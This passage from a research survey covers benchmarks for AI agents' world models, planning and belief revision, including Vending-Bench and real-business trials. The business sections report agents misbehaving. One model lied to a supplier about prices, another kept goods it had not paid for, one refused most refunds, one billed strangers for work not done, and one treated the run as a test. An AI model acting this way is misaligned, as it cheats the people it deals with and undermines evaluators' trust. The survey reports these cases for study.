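The evidence on belief revision comes from reading the models' reasoning and is less systematic. Warrier and colleagues found that models often noticed that the test contradicted the rules they had learned but relied on those rules anyway, especially in masked-frame prediction. In the notes on 6JVMF, Claude did revise its account when the blue cell moved by itself, first to gravity, then to an oscillation and then to steady upward movement, but it never considered that the movement might be random. It also described the same step, from (7, 7) to (6, 7), as a move left during exploration and a move up during the test.

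Warrier and colleagues call their explanation of people's resets a conjecture, and these measurements don't show that a model would score higher if it reset more. A tester could check this by making models reset, or by giving them recordings of people's exploration before the test, similar to the control missing from the story puzzles.

### Static probes of models trained on recordings

Researchers can also question a model that has never acted in any environment. In 2024, Vafa and several co-authors studied models trained on taxi routes and found that they made accurate predictions but had an incoherent model of the streets. They compared a model's output on one task with the known truth. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) instead examines what a model does when it must learn something new from a little data, because a good world model should help with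 that.

Their main example is planetary motion. They trained a neural network of 109 million parameters, small by current standards, on the positions of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. It learned to predict the next positions almost perfectly, with an *R*² above 0.9999 (1 would be perfect) in solar systems it had not seen. Those orbits follow from Newton's law of gravitation, under which the force between a planet and its sun is

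*F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant.

Vafa and colleagues then trained the network a little further to output the force on a planet, giving it 1% of the true forces in our solar system as examples. Its other predictions were poor. They next trained it on force sizes from 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for the formula that best described its output. Five different samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, all wrong. One was *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), and another was *F* ∝ sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*₁). Three of the five did not include distance, so a planet twice as far from its sun would feel the same pull instead of a quarter of it. The search found Newton's law every time for a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

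The formulas are only the search program's best summary of the network's bad predictions, so they don't show that the network itself calculates the cosine of a cosine. The test is also a bit harsh on the network. The simulated planets are much lighter than their suns and don't affect one another, so a planet's own mass makes almost no difference to its orbit. Someone who knew Newton's law could not work out that mass from the positions, and so might get the size of the force wrong. But the positions do show the distance, so this doesn't excuse its absence from the formulas.

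The general method, which Vafa and colleagues call an inductive bias probe, is easiest to see in the board game Othello. They trained several kinds of network on 20 million games, written as lists of moves. For the probe, they gave every possible board a random label, 0 or 1, trained the network briefly on a small set of games with these labels, and looked at its guesses for other games. A network that thinks in terms of boards should give the same guess for two lists of moves that lead to the same board. It should also often give different guesses for different boards. The probe measures both:

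- *R* = P(same guess | same board)
- *D* = P(different guesses | different boards)

The second number is necessary because a network that always guesses 0 gets a perfect *R*.

All the networks were good at Othello in the ordinary sense that their top prediction was a legal move about 90% of the time. Yet training on millions of games had not taught a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to sort games by their boards. Its *R* was 0.703 with the training and 0.708 without it, and its *D* was 0.624 with the training and 0.843 without it. Other types of network gained more in *R*, but usually lost in *D*.

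When Vafa and colleagues trained one of the networks to draw the board, it often drew a wrong board that allowed exactly the same next moves as the right one. It had learned little beyond what it needed to predict legal moves, much as the theory of value equivalence would suggest. Networks that did better on the probe were also better at learning new tasks about the board, such as working out which player had more pieces.

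These findings show that a model can predict the next step very well and still have a poor world model, as critics of static benchmarks suspect. But the probe that exposed the problem is itself static, so the strong claim that only interaction can reveal a bad world model is hard to defend. The method also requires the tester to know the true state of the world behind each input. That is easy for orbits and board games, but nobody can write down the full state of an office or a market.

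### Success inside a faulty simulation

When a language model simulates the environment, mistakes in its world model can make another agent look better than it is. Long, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Traces to Agentic Worlds*, had one model choose actions in a text game while a second model predicted the game's replies. They then replayed those actions in the real game to check whether they still worked. This tests the simulating model's knowledge rather than what an agent has learned by exploring.

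They compared two simulators on tasks from ALFWorld, a game of household chores, and SciWorld, a game of science experiments. The first simulator was a model with an ordinary prompt. The second, Trace2Env, consults a reference work compiled from recordings of real play and keeps a record of the current state, such as what the player is carrying.

| | Success in the real game | Success in the simulation | Success when replayed |
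|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, ordinary prompt | 93% | 97% | 3% |
| ALFWorld, Trace2Env | 93% | 88% | 85% |
| SciWorld, ordinary prompt | 85% | 92.5% | 45% |
| SciWorld, Trace2Env | 85% | 87.5% | 60% |

The simulator with the ordinary prompt produced the highest success rates, but they were the least trustworthy. In one ALFWorld task, the agent was carrying a box of tissues and used the command "put" to place it. The real game doesn't support that command, so nothing should have happened. The simulator reported that the box was in place and treated it as placed from then on, so the agent got credit for a task it had not done. Trace2Env correctly left the box in the agent's hands. The agent then checked what it was carrying, asked for help, found that the right command was "move", and completed the task.

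The fall from 97% to 3% may exaggerate how bad the first simulator was. Household chores often end with putting something somewhere, so getting one command wrong could make a large share of the replays fail. Trace2Env also had 40 recordings of successful play to learn from, which would have shown the right command. And in a replay, unlike in live play, the agent can't react when the real game rejects an action.

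Even so, the replay exposed a fault that did not show up at all in the success rate inside the simulation. Similarly, *World-In-World* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that when programs generated video of what a robot would see, better-looking video did not reliably help an agent complete its tasks, and that how well the video followed the agent's actions mattered more.

Scoring one reply at a time might not have revealed the problem either. Long and colleagues had a judge model score each predicted reply out of 100 in seven other environments, including a command line, websites and an online shop. The ordinary prompt averaged about 69 and Trace2Env about 76.

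## Simulated businesses, long games and other tasks of many steps

Most ARC-AGI-3 games take people only a few minutes, and the AutumnBench worlds are even smaller. To test long-horizon planning, researchers use episodes of thousands of steps, such as a simulated year of running a business. A long episode also gives an agent more chances to forget something, make a mistake or get stuck, so a late failure may have nothing to do with planning.

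### A simulated vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) puts language models in charge of a simulated vending machine. Backlund and Petersson founded Andon Labs, which tests AI agents by having them run businesses.

The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for the machine. It looks up wholesalers online, orders by email and waits a few days for delivery. A second agent does the physical jobs, such as stocking the machine and collecting cash. GPT-4o writes the wholesalers' replies, using real product data. Each action takes between five minutes and five hours of simulated time, and the agent can skip to the next morning. A run lasts 2,000 messages but ends early if the agent can't pay the daily fee for ten days in a row. The agent sees only the last 30,000 tokens of its history, but it can save notes in a scratchpad and two databases.

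The program gives each product a reference price, a normal level of sales and a price elasticity, then adjusts sales for weekday, season, weather and variety. Suppose a drink normally sells ten a day at $2, costs $1 wholesale, and loses 1.5% of its sales for every 1% increase in price. The daily profit is $10 at $2, $10.20 at $2.20 and $9.20 at $1.80, so moderate pricing errors cost little. Cutting the wholesale price to 70 cents raises the profit at $2 to $13. An agent can learn most of this by trying a price and checking the next morning's sales report.

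To make good decisions, the agent therefore rarely has to plan further ahead than the next delivery or two. The main exception is early in the run, when the agent has little cash and spending it on slow-selling stock delays everything else. The run is long mostly because the agent repeats a short cycle many times.

The score is net worth, which is the sum of cash, money still in the machine, and unsold stock at its wholesale price. Each model had five runs, and one person played once for five hours.

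| | Average net worth | Worst run | Average units sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 1,560 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 831 |
| One person | $844 | $844 | 344 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 258 |

The score is a poor measure of how long an agent keeps working sensibly. Simulated time passes only when the agent uses a tool, so an agent that gives up early and just writes replies loses hardly any more money. Sonnet's worst result, $476, equals the starting money minus 12 daily fees, and it sold nothing in at least one run. GPT-4o sold at least 108 items in every run but averaged less than $476.

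### How the runs collapsed

The failures usually began when the agent assumed that goods had arrived by the morning of the delivery date in the supplier's email. The goods often came later that day, so the agent's attempt to stock the machine failed. Waiting or checking again would have solved the problem.

In its shortest run, Sonnet declared the business closed, noticed that the $2 fee was still leaving its account, and reported this to the FBI as a cybercrime. Claude 3.5 Haiku accused a supplier of keeping its money and eventually gave the supplier one second to pay. After a similar misunderstanding, o3-mini spent about 1,300 messages typing out the names of tools instead of calling them. One Gemini 2.0 Flash run recovered after the agent noticed, from the date of an old email, that the goods had arrived after it tried and failed to stock them.

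These are failures to keep track of the situation and to give up a wrong belief. They are weak evidence about whether the models could plan, because the plans would have worked if the agents had checked the storeroom again. This is clear from the transcripts but not from the net worth figures. But in its best run, Sonnet tracked daily sales and worked out that they rose at weekends, which the human player missed.

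Backlund and Petersson doubt that memory limits explain the breakdowns. On average, Sonnet stopped making sales 51 days after its history had filled the 30,000-token window, and across nine models the day the window filled was almost uncorrelated with the day sales stopped (0.17). This is evidence against the idea that models get worse simply because their input keeps growing, since the input stops growing once the window is full. It is much weaker evidence against forgetting, because old messages start to drop out only when the window is full, and for seven of the nine models sales stopped, on average, after that point.

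### Vending-Bench 2 in 2026

The successor, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, runs for a full simulated year and scores only the final bank balance, which removes the reward for stopping early. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Suppliers may now overcharge, change their terms or go out of business, deliveries may arrive late, and customers may demand refunds. The agent also has better tools for notes and reminders.

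The results below come from the September 2026 leaderboard and from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). They are averages of five or six runs.

| Model | Final balance | Multiple of the starting $500 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | 29 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | 22 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | 21 |
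| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | 19 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | 18 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,422 | 11 |
| Grok 4.3 | $35 | 0.07 |

The best models no longer lose coherence over a simulated year. Andon Labs reports that they use their tools at a steady rate throughout and are good at getting low prices from suppliers. This fits the drink example, where the wholesale price mattered more than the selling price. The designers estimate that a good strategy would make more than $60,000 in a year, about four times Astra's result. Since the best models already stay coherent all year, the remaining gap probably has more to do with business judgement than with endurance.

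The Vending-Bench 2 ranking differs a good deal from the one on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 4.7 scored 0.18% on ARC-AGI-3 and Opus 5 scored 30.2%, but on Vending-Bench 2 they are $245 apart, with reported spreads of $1,181 and $2,094. Claude Fable 5.2, which had the top ARC-AGI-3 score in December, came 12th on Vending-Bench 2, according to *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. Fable placed small orders that didn't qualify for wholesale prices and bargained weakly.

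Fable also recognised that it was in a test. It recalled from the benchmark's paper that each product has an elasticity, a reference price and base sales, suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a set-up, and took customers' complaints for test questions. Knowing how demand works should have helped it set prices, and its suspicion may have made it too cautious, but nobody seems to have tested either effect. Either way, a model that has read about the simulator isn't learning the rules only by trading in it.

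The score also depends on whether an agent is willing to treat others unfairly to make money. Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that its previous one had charged about 21% less than it really had. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had never paid for, and Grok 4.7 refused most refunds. Andon Labs says that GPT-6 Astra never lied and still came first, so a good score doesn't require dishonesty. But two agents that plan equally well could finish thousands of dollars apart because only one pays refunds.

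*AutoVend* (2026), a newer simulation of vending across several sites, argues that final outcomes alone reveal little about why agents succeed or fail. Business simulations now also cover online shops and supermarkets, and some trace gains and losses to particular actions, which would at least separate the effect of a bad purchase from that of a refused refund.

### Real shops and real customers

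Andon Labs and Anthropic tried something similar with a real shop in Anthropic's office. IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) reports that in the first phase the agent could find suppliers, set prices and manage stock, but it lost money through mistakes and through discounts that customers talked it into. The second phase went better, but by then the companies had changed the model, the instructions, the tools and the division of roles, so nobody can tell which change helped.

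In June 2026 Lukas Petersson, one of Andon Labs' founders, told Fortune (2026) that after a year he doubted humans could do much better. He has an obvious interest in saying so, and office machines are a fairly easy test. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven of them, all in the offices of AI and related companies, where people restock them when an agent asks. The test is harder when customers set out to cheat the agent. Reporters at the Wall Street Journal persuaded one machine's agent to give away its whole stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

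Agents have done worse at running bigger businesses. In April 2026 Andon Labs gave an agent built on Google's Gemini a budget of $21,000 to run a café in Stockholm. Within about a month it had spent more than $16,000 and taken in $5,700 (Landymore, 2026, *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*). Some of the money went on setting up, but the agent also bought 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff. It ordered too much bread on some days and failed to order any in time on others. An Andon Labs employee blamed the context window, saying the agent forgot old orders once they dropped out of it. If that is right, including a list of past orders in every prompt might have fixed much of the problem without making the model any better at planning.

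The December 2026 trial was the most systematic. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five real businesses with $1,000 apiece and ran them for 77 hours. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists the result of every business:

| Model | Sales | Result of each business | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | −$18, −$30, −$64, −$81, −$254 | −$89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | −$95, −$104, −$134, −$177, −$503 | −$203 |
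| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | −$130, −$265, −$273, −$303, −$311 | −$256 |

All 15 businesses lost money, even before counting the cost of running the models. An agent that did nothing would have beaten all three, and Astra came close to doing nothing. It spent just $65 per business on advertising and sold nothing (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). It turned away a Santa actor who could have done the job in time, because it read a rule about delivery within 24 hours too strictly. According to 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), Andon Labs said that Astra had calculated that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy, but had based this conclusion more on pessimism than on data. The ranking therefore doesn't show whether an agent made a sound forecast or was just timid.

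It doesn't reliably separate Astra from Fable either. With five businesses each, the $113 difference between their averages has a standard error of about $88. Fable's average also depends heavily on one business, which sold printed funeral programmes. That business had the highest revenue of Fable's five, $338 from two sales, but lost $503.

The trial is even weaker evidence about long-horizon planning, because 77 hours is a short time for a new company. A business that spends money in its first three days to win customers for the following year would look like a failure at the end of the trial. The trial also had no human comparison group. The nearest comparison is the share of people who bought something after clicking on an advertisement, which was 1.7% for Fable and is typically about 4% for businesses run by people.

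Two trials by another company, Bottleneck Labs, had similar results. *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* describes an agent that took over a live phone app for 24 hours. It improved the code, spent most of the day looking for a way to reach customers, and gained five users and no revenue. In *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven agents with $300 each earned nothing in 72 hours. Almost all chose to be inactive for most of that time, one for more than 40 hours in a row. Another billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it hadn't done.

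One likely reason agents multiply their money in the simulation and lose it outside is that Vending-Bench gives them a business to run. The prompt tells the agent to buy popular products from wholesalers and stock the machine, and the program provides the customers. In the December trial, agents had to find something that strangers wanted and persuade them to buy it. That takes more strategy, but also knowledge of the market, good advertisements and some luck, and the losses don't show which of these was missing.

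### Following a plan for many turns

Researchers can test how much of a model's failure on a long task comes from planning by giving it the plan. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* does this with a simple task. The model gets a dictionary that pairs five-letter words with numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn it receives a word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. If "apple" is 12, "chair" is −5 and "stone" is 30, the correct answers are 12, 7 and 37. Because the model is given both the plan (the sequence of words) and the knowledge it needs (the dictionary), the task tests only execution.

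The researchers tested Qwen3 and Gemma3 models of 4 to 32 billion parameters, without letting them reason before answering. All but the smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake by turn 15 in more than half of its attempts. At a steady accuracy of 99% per turn, it would have taken until about turn 69 for half of its attempts to contain a mistake. Larger models completed more turns before making a mistake, although they had no more knowledge of the task than the smaller ones.

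Accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on. A turn counts as correct if the model adds the new number correctly to its own last total, even if that total was wrong. In the example, a model that began with 13 instead of 12 would still get credit for answering 8 next. The decline must therefore have a cause other than wrong totals being carried forward.

The researchers considered two explanations: a long history lowers accuracy by itself, or the model's own errors in that history make new ones more likely. To separate them, they replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones and controlled how many were wrong. With a perfect history, models of more than 200 billion parameters were still almost perfect at turn 100, so length alone had little effect on them. As the share of wrong answers in the history rose, their accuracy at that turn fell, an effect the researchers call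 self-conditioning. Language models learn to continue a text in the way it has been going, so a history full of wrong sums makes another wrong sum more likely. Increasing the size of the model didn't fix this, and asking the model to check its answers didn't fully fix it either.

Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning may have taught these models to aim for the right answer instead of a likely continuation. They also suggest that the models may work out each turn afresh because the harness removes their earlier reasoning.

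Reasoning also let models do far more steps in a single turn. The pass mark was 80%, and when given many words at once, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Without reasoning, even the largest models the researchers tried failed when they had to add more than six numbers.

Other evidence for self-conditioning is mixed. The researchers also report it in ALFWorld's household chores and in a simulated online shop. Laban and Hayashi's conversations also suggest it, since GPT-4o did about 14 points worse when it could see its own earlier attempts. But *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* found that a constant risk of failure per step usually fitted agents' results best, whereas strong self-conditioning should make that risk rise. The o3-mini run that typed out tool names 1,300 times looks very much like a model copying its own mistake. Since o3-mini reasons before answering,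 such reasoning may not prevent self-conditioning beyond simple sums.

In this experiment, a fixed test was enough to measure endurance, one of the main things that long episodes measure, and to find one cause of its decline. The task is not interactive, because the next word never depends on what the model answers, and the test with artificial histories is a static question.

### Long games and what models already know

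Games such as Pokémon and NetHack take thousands of moves, and an early choice can matter hours later. This makes them seem better tests of planning, but a model can draw on the large amount that people have written about them. Pokémon's map and story are the same in every playthrough, so a model that has learned a walkthrough can take the plan from memory. NetHack builds a new dungeon each time, which makes a memorised route useless, but players' guides to its monsters and items still apply.

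The harness may also handle part of the task. If it reads the map from the game's memory and a separate program finds the routes, reaching the end is weak evidence that the model can navigate. If it keeps a list of goals, the model doesn't have to remember them. A completed game therefore means little without a description of the harness and some check on what the model knew beforehand. New games like those in ARC-AGI-3 largely avoid the problem of prior knowledge, but they are short.

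### Tasks measured in human hours

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes what is probably the best-known measure of how long a task AI can do. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time a human expert needs for tasks that the model is predicted to complete half the time. METR runs each agent six times on each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then fits an S-shaped curve to the success rates and finds the human completion time at which the curve crosses 50%.

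GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so it doesn't have an even chance on every task of that length. The horizon also doesn't mean that GPT-5 can work alone for that long.

The horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released early in 2026, was about 12 hours. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Measurements below 16 hours also rest partly on estimated human times, because METR (2026) had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

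A task with a long horizon in this sense need not involve many decisions that depend on one another. Suppose two programming jobs each take an expert eight hours. In the first, the expert spends six hours reading the manual for an obscure file format and two hours writing a converter. A model that knows the format from training might write the converter in one go. In the second, a system keeps crashing, and each repair uncovers another fault that can be understood only from the earlier ones. Both count as eight hours, but only the second requires the agent to take many dependent steps. METR says that agents often take fewer actions than people because they can write code in one shot and have less to look up.

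METR tries to exclude tasks that are long only because they are repetitive. It counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since many people could divide them up. The same rule would exclude GPT-5's 2,176 additions, which would take a person about three hours at five seconds each. The rule makes it more likely that the steps of a METR task depend on one another, but it doesn't measure how far ahead the agent has to think.

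### How far ahead the tests make an agent look

By that standard, the long tests differ much more than their lengths suggest:

| Test | How far ahead a good choice must look | What else the result depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Running totals | Not at all | Endurance |
| Vending-Bench 2 | Usually a delivery or two | Bargaining, keeping track of stock, honesty |
| The 77-hour businesses | At most 77 hours | Knowledge of the market, advertising, luck |
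| Pokémon | Hours of play, for someone without a walkthrough | Prior knowledge, help from the harness |
| METR's tasks | Varies from task to task | Technical knowledge and skill |

None of these tests isolates planning. The running totals come closest to isolating a single skill, execution. Researchers could separate the two by running Vending-Bench 2 with and without a good written strategy in the prompt. If agents made far more money with the strategy, the lack of one would explain much of the gap between $15,515 and $60,000. If they made about the same amount, the problem would lie in carrying the strategy out.

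## Tests of whether agents revise what they believe and keep what they learn

Some Vending-Bench runs collapsed because the agent kept believing its goods had arrived when the storeroom was still empty. A long simulation can reveal such mistakes, but its final balance depends on too many other things to measure how well an agent updates. More direct tests deliberately alter the environment, or set a series of related tasks, and track how the agent's performance changes.

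### Three kinds of updating

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) includes a task in which an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The agent can run up to 15 trial queries per question and loses credit for each one. The database is deliberately hard to interpret. A column called "vrf" marks verified purchases, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for other goods. After question 20, the designers change the database, for example by adding a column of updated electronics prices while leaving the old one in place.

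If each question is an episode, the task calls for three kinds of updating:

- **Improving within an episode.** A query fails, and the agent uses the error to write a better one.
- **Keeping lessons for later episodes.** The agent remembers what "vrf" means and doesn't have to work it out again.
- **Noticing that the world has changed.** The old price column still returns numbers after question 20, so an agent that trusts its notes gets a plausible wrong answer and no error message.

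An agent can be good at keeping what it learns and bad at revising it, or the reverse. Careful notes reduce the number of queries it needs, but they may cause mistakes once the information in them is outdated. An agent with no memory never uses outdated information, but it has to start from scratch on every question.

### Scores for learning and forgetting

A learning curve shows how performance changes as an agent gains experience. In this invented example, the database changes after question 5:

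| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial queries | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The agent takes three questions and ten extra queries to get back to one query per question. It took three questions and nine extra queries to learn the original database. If the questions are equally hard, its old knowledge didn't help it learn the new version and may have slowed it down.

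To measure how tasks affect one another, testers can pause the learning now and then and test the agent on every task, including those it hasn't practised yet. Suppose an agent practises tasks A, B and C in that order:

| Score (%) | Task A | Task B | Task C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any practice | 40 | 50 | 30 |
| After practising A | 70 | 56 | 30 |
| After practising B | 60 | 80 | 24 |
| After practising C | 55 | 74 | 60 |

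The agent scores 30 points higher on each task right after practising it than before any practice. Forward transfer, the effect of earlier practice on a task still to come, is +6 points for B and −6 for C, so the two average to zero even though both tasks were affected. Backward transfer is the effect of later practice on an earlier task, and it is called forgetting when it is negative. The agent loses 15 points on A and 6 on B this way. Its average score rises from 40 to 63, but an agent that gained only 23 points on each task and forgot nothing would finish with the same average.

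### Why the control needs its memory erased

A high average can also come from an agent that learns nothing. Suppose one agent scores 80 out of 100 on a series of tasks, and would still score 80 if its memory were erased before each task. Another scores 50 with its memory and 20 without. The first is the better choice for the job, but only the second has learned from the series. Scores that rise over the series don't prove learning either, because the later tasks may be easier. To control for both problems, testers can run the same agent on the same tasks without its memory.

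Asawa and colleagues divide the difference by the room for improvement:

gain = (score with memory − score without) / (maximum score − score without).

The second agent's gain is 30/80, or 37.5%, and the first agent's is zero. In Asawa and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5.4 with a notepad had a reward of 8.0%, on a scale where 0 is GPT-5.4 without memory and 100% is the maximum. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had a reward of only 3.5%, but its gain was 18.2%, compared with 7.8% for GPT-5.4. Sonnet therefore learned more from experience, even though its reward was no better. Asawa and colleagues averaged five runs with memory but ran each task only once without it, so the uncertainty about these gains is probably larger than their stated margins of about three points.

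### Choosing which beliefs to check

An agent's notes can be correct when it writes them but wrong ten steps later. The agent can often work out the effects of its own actions from its history, but that history is little help if someone else moves an object or blocks a route. Song and Cai's *Ask the World Before Acting* (2026) introduces EnvProbe, a system that uses some of an agent's steps to check its beliefs.

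Before each action, EnvProbe gives every stored belief four scores between 0 and 1 and adds them up. The scores measure how much the belief matters to the task, how directly the planned action depends on it, how long ago the agent last checked it, and the agent's stated uncertainty about it. For an agent about to carry a parcel through a gate, "the gate is open" might get 1 + 1 + 0.8 + 0.1 = 2.9, and "the office lamp is off" might get 0.2 + 0 + 1 + 0.5 = 1.7. If the highest total passes a threshold and the agent has checks left, it checks that belief, corrects it if necessary and plans again. In this example the agent checks the gate even though it is 90% sure that the gate is open, so it can catch a mistake it would miss if it checked only beliefs it was unsure about.

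Song and Cai tested this with GPT-4o mini, an old model by 2026, in three small environments: one with objects that move and locks that change, one with tools that depend on one another, and one with a map whose connections change. They measured the share of beliefs that were correct at the end of an episode. In the tool environment, 43.1% were correct with EnvProbe and 31.3% with checks at regular intervals. In the other two environments combined, the shares were 34.1% and 30.3%.

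The smaller gain may not be an improvement over never checking. In another of Song and Cai's comparisons, an agent that made no checks scored 38.7% in those two environments. One policy appears with both 35.2% and 30.3%, so the comparisons seem to come from different sets of runs and don't establish whether checking helped there.

Song and Cai have no direct evidence that the checks caused the larger gain. They counted how often a check corrected a wrong belief, and in the tool environment the count for EnvProbe was zero. The count is probably faulty, because it was also zero for a policy that is told which beliefs are wrong. Song and Cai attribute the zeros to limitations of their scoring program.

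More accurate beliefs didn't always help the agent complete its tasks. When Song and Cai removed the agent's stated uncertainty from the total, final accuracy in the tool environment rose from 43.1% to 48.8%, but the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 20.5% to 8.2%. Every check uses a step that the agent could have spent on the task, so a test that scores only beliefs would favour an agent that keeps checking even if it never finishes its tasks.

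### Contradictory evidence in a fixed prompt

A static test can measure part of this ability, and in some ways more exactly. The tester states a belief, presents evidence against it and asks for a revised belief. For example, a system might be told that a door is unlocked with probability 90%, and that a sensor which is right 80% of the time now reports it locked. The correct revised probability is

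0.9 × 0.2 / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) ≈ 69%.

A system that still answers 90% has ignored the evidence, and one that answers 20% has forgotten what it knew before. In a live episode, systems that answer 69% and 90% might both walk up to the door and try the handle, so an observer could not tell them apart by their actions.

The same method works on mistakes from real episodes. Asawa and colleagues found that models often kept early wrong beliefs after feedback that their answers were wrong. A tester could cut the transcript right after that feedback, give it to several models and ask each what it now believes about the database. The models would then all have the same evidence, which rarely happens when each runs its own queries.

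A fixed prompt can't test whether the agent would have looked for the evidence. Song and Cai point out that more reflection won't correct a belief if the agent still has to get the necessary information from the environment. The prompt may also make the contradiction too obvious, because a belief and a conflicting report are easy to compare in a short text. In a live episode, the conflicting report may be one line among thousands, and the agent isn't told that anything has changed. Models face the same situation in AutumnBench's change-detection test, where they did no better than blind waiting.

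### Plain history against memory systems

Testing whether agents learn across tasks requires tasks with something in common. *Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) describes StreamBench (2024) as a single shuffled pass through a set of problems, with feedback only on whether each answer is right. In LifelongAgentBench (2025), later problems require the same skills as earlier ones. Asawa and colleagues object that the benchmark specifies these skills, such as particular database commands, in advance, and that models may already have learned them in training.

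They therefore built their six tasks around facts that a model can't know beforehand. Besides the database, the tasks cover software repairs, radio signals, disease studies, sales forecasts and poker. In the poker task, the agent plays 120 hands against opponents with fixed habits. One opponent, which calls every bet, plays hands 1 to 20, is replaced by an aggressive player, and returns for hands 51 to 60. Its return tests whether the agent remembers how to beat it.

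The results favoured the simplest form of memory, which keeps the whole history in the model's context:

| Memory | Model | Reward | Gain | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.3% | 25.4% | $30 |
| Whole history | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 20.1% | $18 |
| Mem0, which retrieves the ten most relevant memories | GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 20.2% | $18 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.5% | 18.2% | $32 |
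| ACE, which maintains a playbook of lessons | GPT-5.4 | 4.6% | 8.6% | $63 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 8.0% | 7.8% | $14 |

With GPT-5.4, Mem0 produced about the same gain as the plain history, while the notepad and ACE produced less than half as much. A summary can leave out a detail that later matters, or turn a coincidence into a rule. But the series are fairly short, from 12 forecasts to 120 poker hands, which favours keeping the full history. In a longer series, the history would no longer fit in the context window.

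Even the best system, Sonnet with its whole history, learned little in three of the six tasks. It did barely better at poker, software repairs and disease studies than Sonnet did without any history.

### Task order and overwritten lessons

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?*, tested what happens when the type of task changes during a series. They gave Gemini 3.6 Flash blocks of 50 practice tasks and tested it on separate tasks after each block. It didn't know when a new block had begun. They used four orders:

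- three databases on different subjects;
- requests with missing information, then requests with everything supplied;
- science experiments, then requests for software tools, then a database;
- two databases, then both types of request.

They compared three methods that change the harness and leave the weights alone. ReasoningBank stores lessons and retrieves the one from the most similar past task. GEPA rewrites a section of the prompt that the model gets with every task. Meta-Harness can edit the prompt, the memory files and the program that runs the agent. The table gives averages over the four orders, in percentage points:

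| Method | Gain on each task type after its own block | Loss from other blocks | Gain at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoningBank | 3.3 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| GEPA | 6.2 | 4.3 | 3.7 |
| Meta-Harness | 2.2 | 2.1 | 1.4 |

The middle column is the sum of forgetting and any drop below the starting score before a task type's own block. Chen and colleagues conclude that methods which learn more also lose more. Part of this pattern could come from how gains and losses are calculated. A task type's score at the end of its own block counts towards both its gain and its later loss, so a lucky score there makes a method look better at learning and worse at remembering. The formula for losses also counts drops but not rises, so some random variation looks like forgetting.

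The agents' behaviour is better evidence that the forgetting is real. In the second order, the agent should ask the user for missing information in the first block, but loses credit for unnecessary questions in the next. With GEPA, accuracy on requests with missing information rose by 15.5 points in the first block, then fell by 13. The agent asked a question on about 5% of those requests at the start, 30% after the first block and 11% after the second. The two blocks don't conflict, because "ask if something is missing, otherwise go ahead" is right for both. GEPA replaced the old rule when it only needed to add a condition.

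ReasoningBank doesn't overwrite its lessons, but it still lost 8 of the 12.5 points it had gained on the same requests. It retrieves lessons by similarity, and the two types of request are worded almost identically, so by the end it retrieved a lesson from the other block for 52% of requests with missing information. Retrieval worked much better in the third order, where ReasoningBank never retrieved a lesson from another field for a task once that task's block had begun.

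Task order can change results substantially. When Chen and colleagues mixed the last order's four task types instead of presenting them in blocks, GEPA's final gain fell from 5.8 points to 0.9. A benchmark with one fixed order can't show how much its results depend on that order.

### Familiar and unfamiliar puzzles
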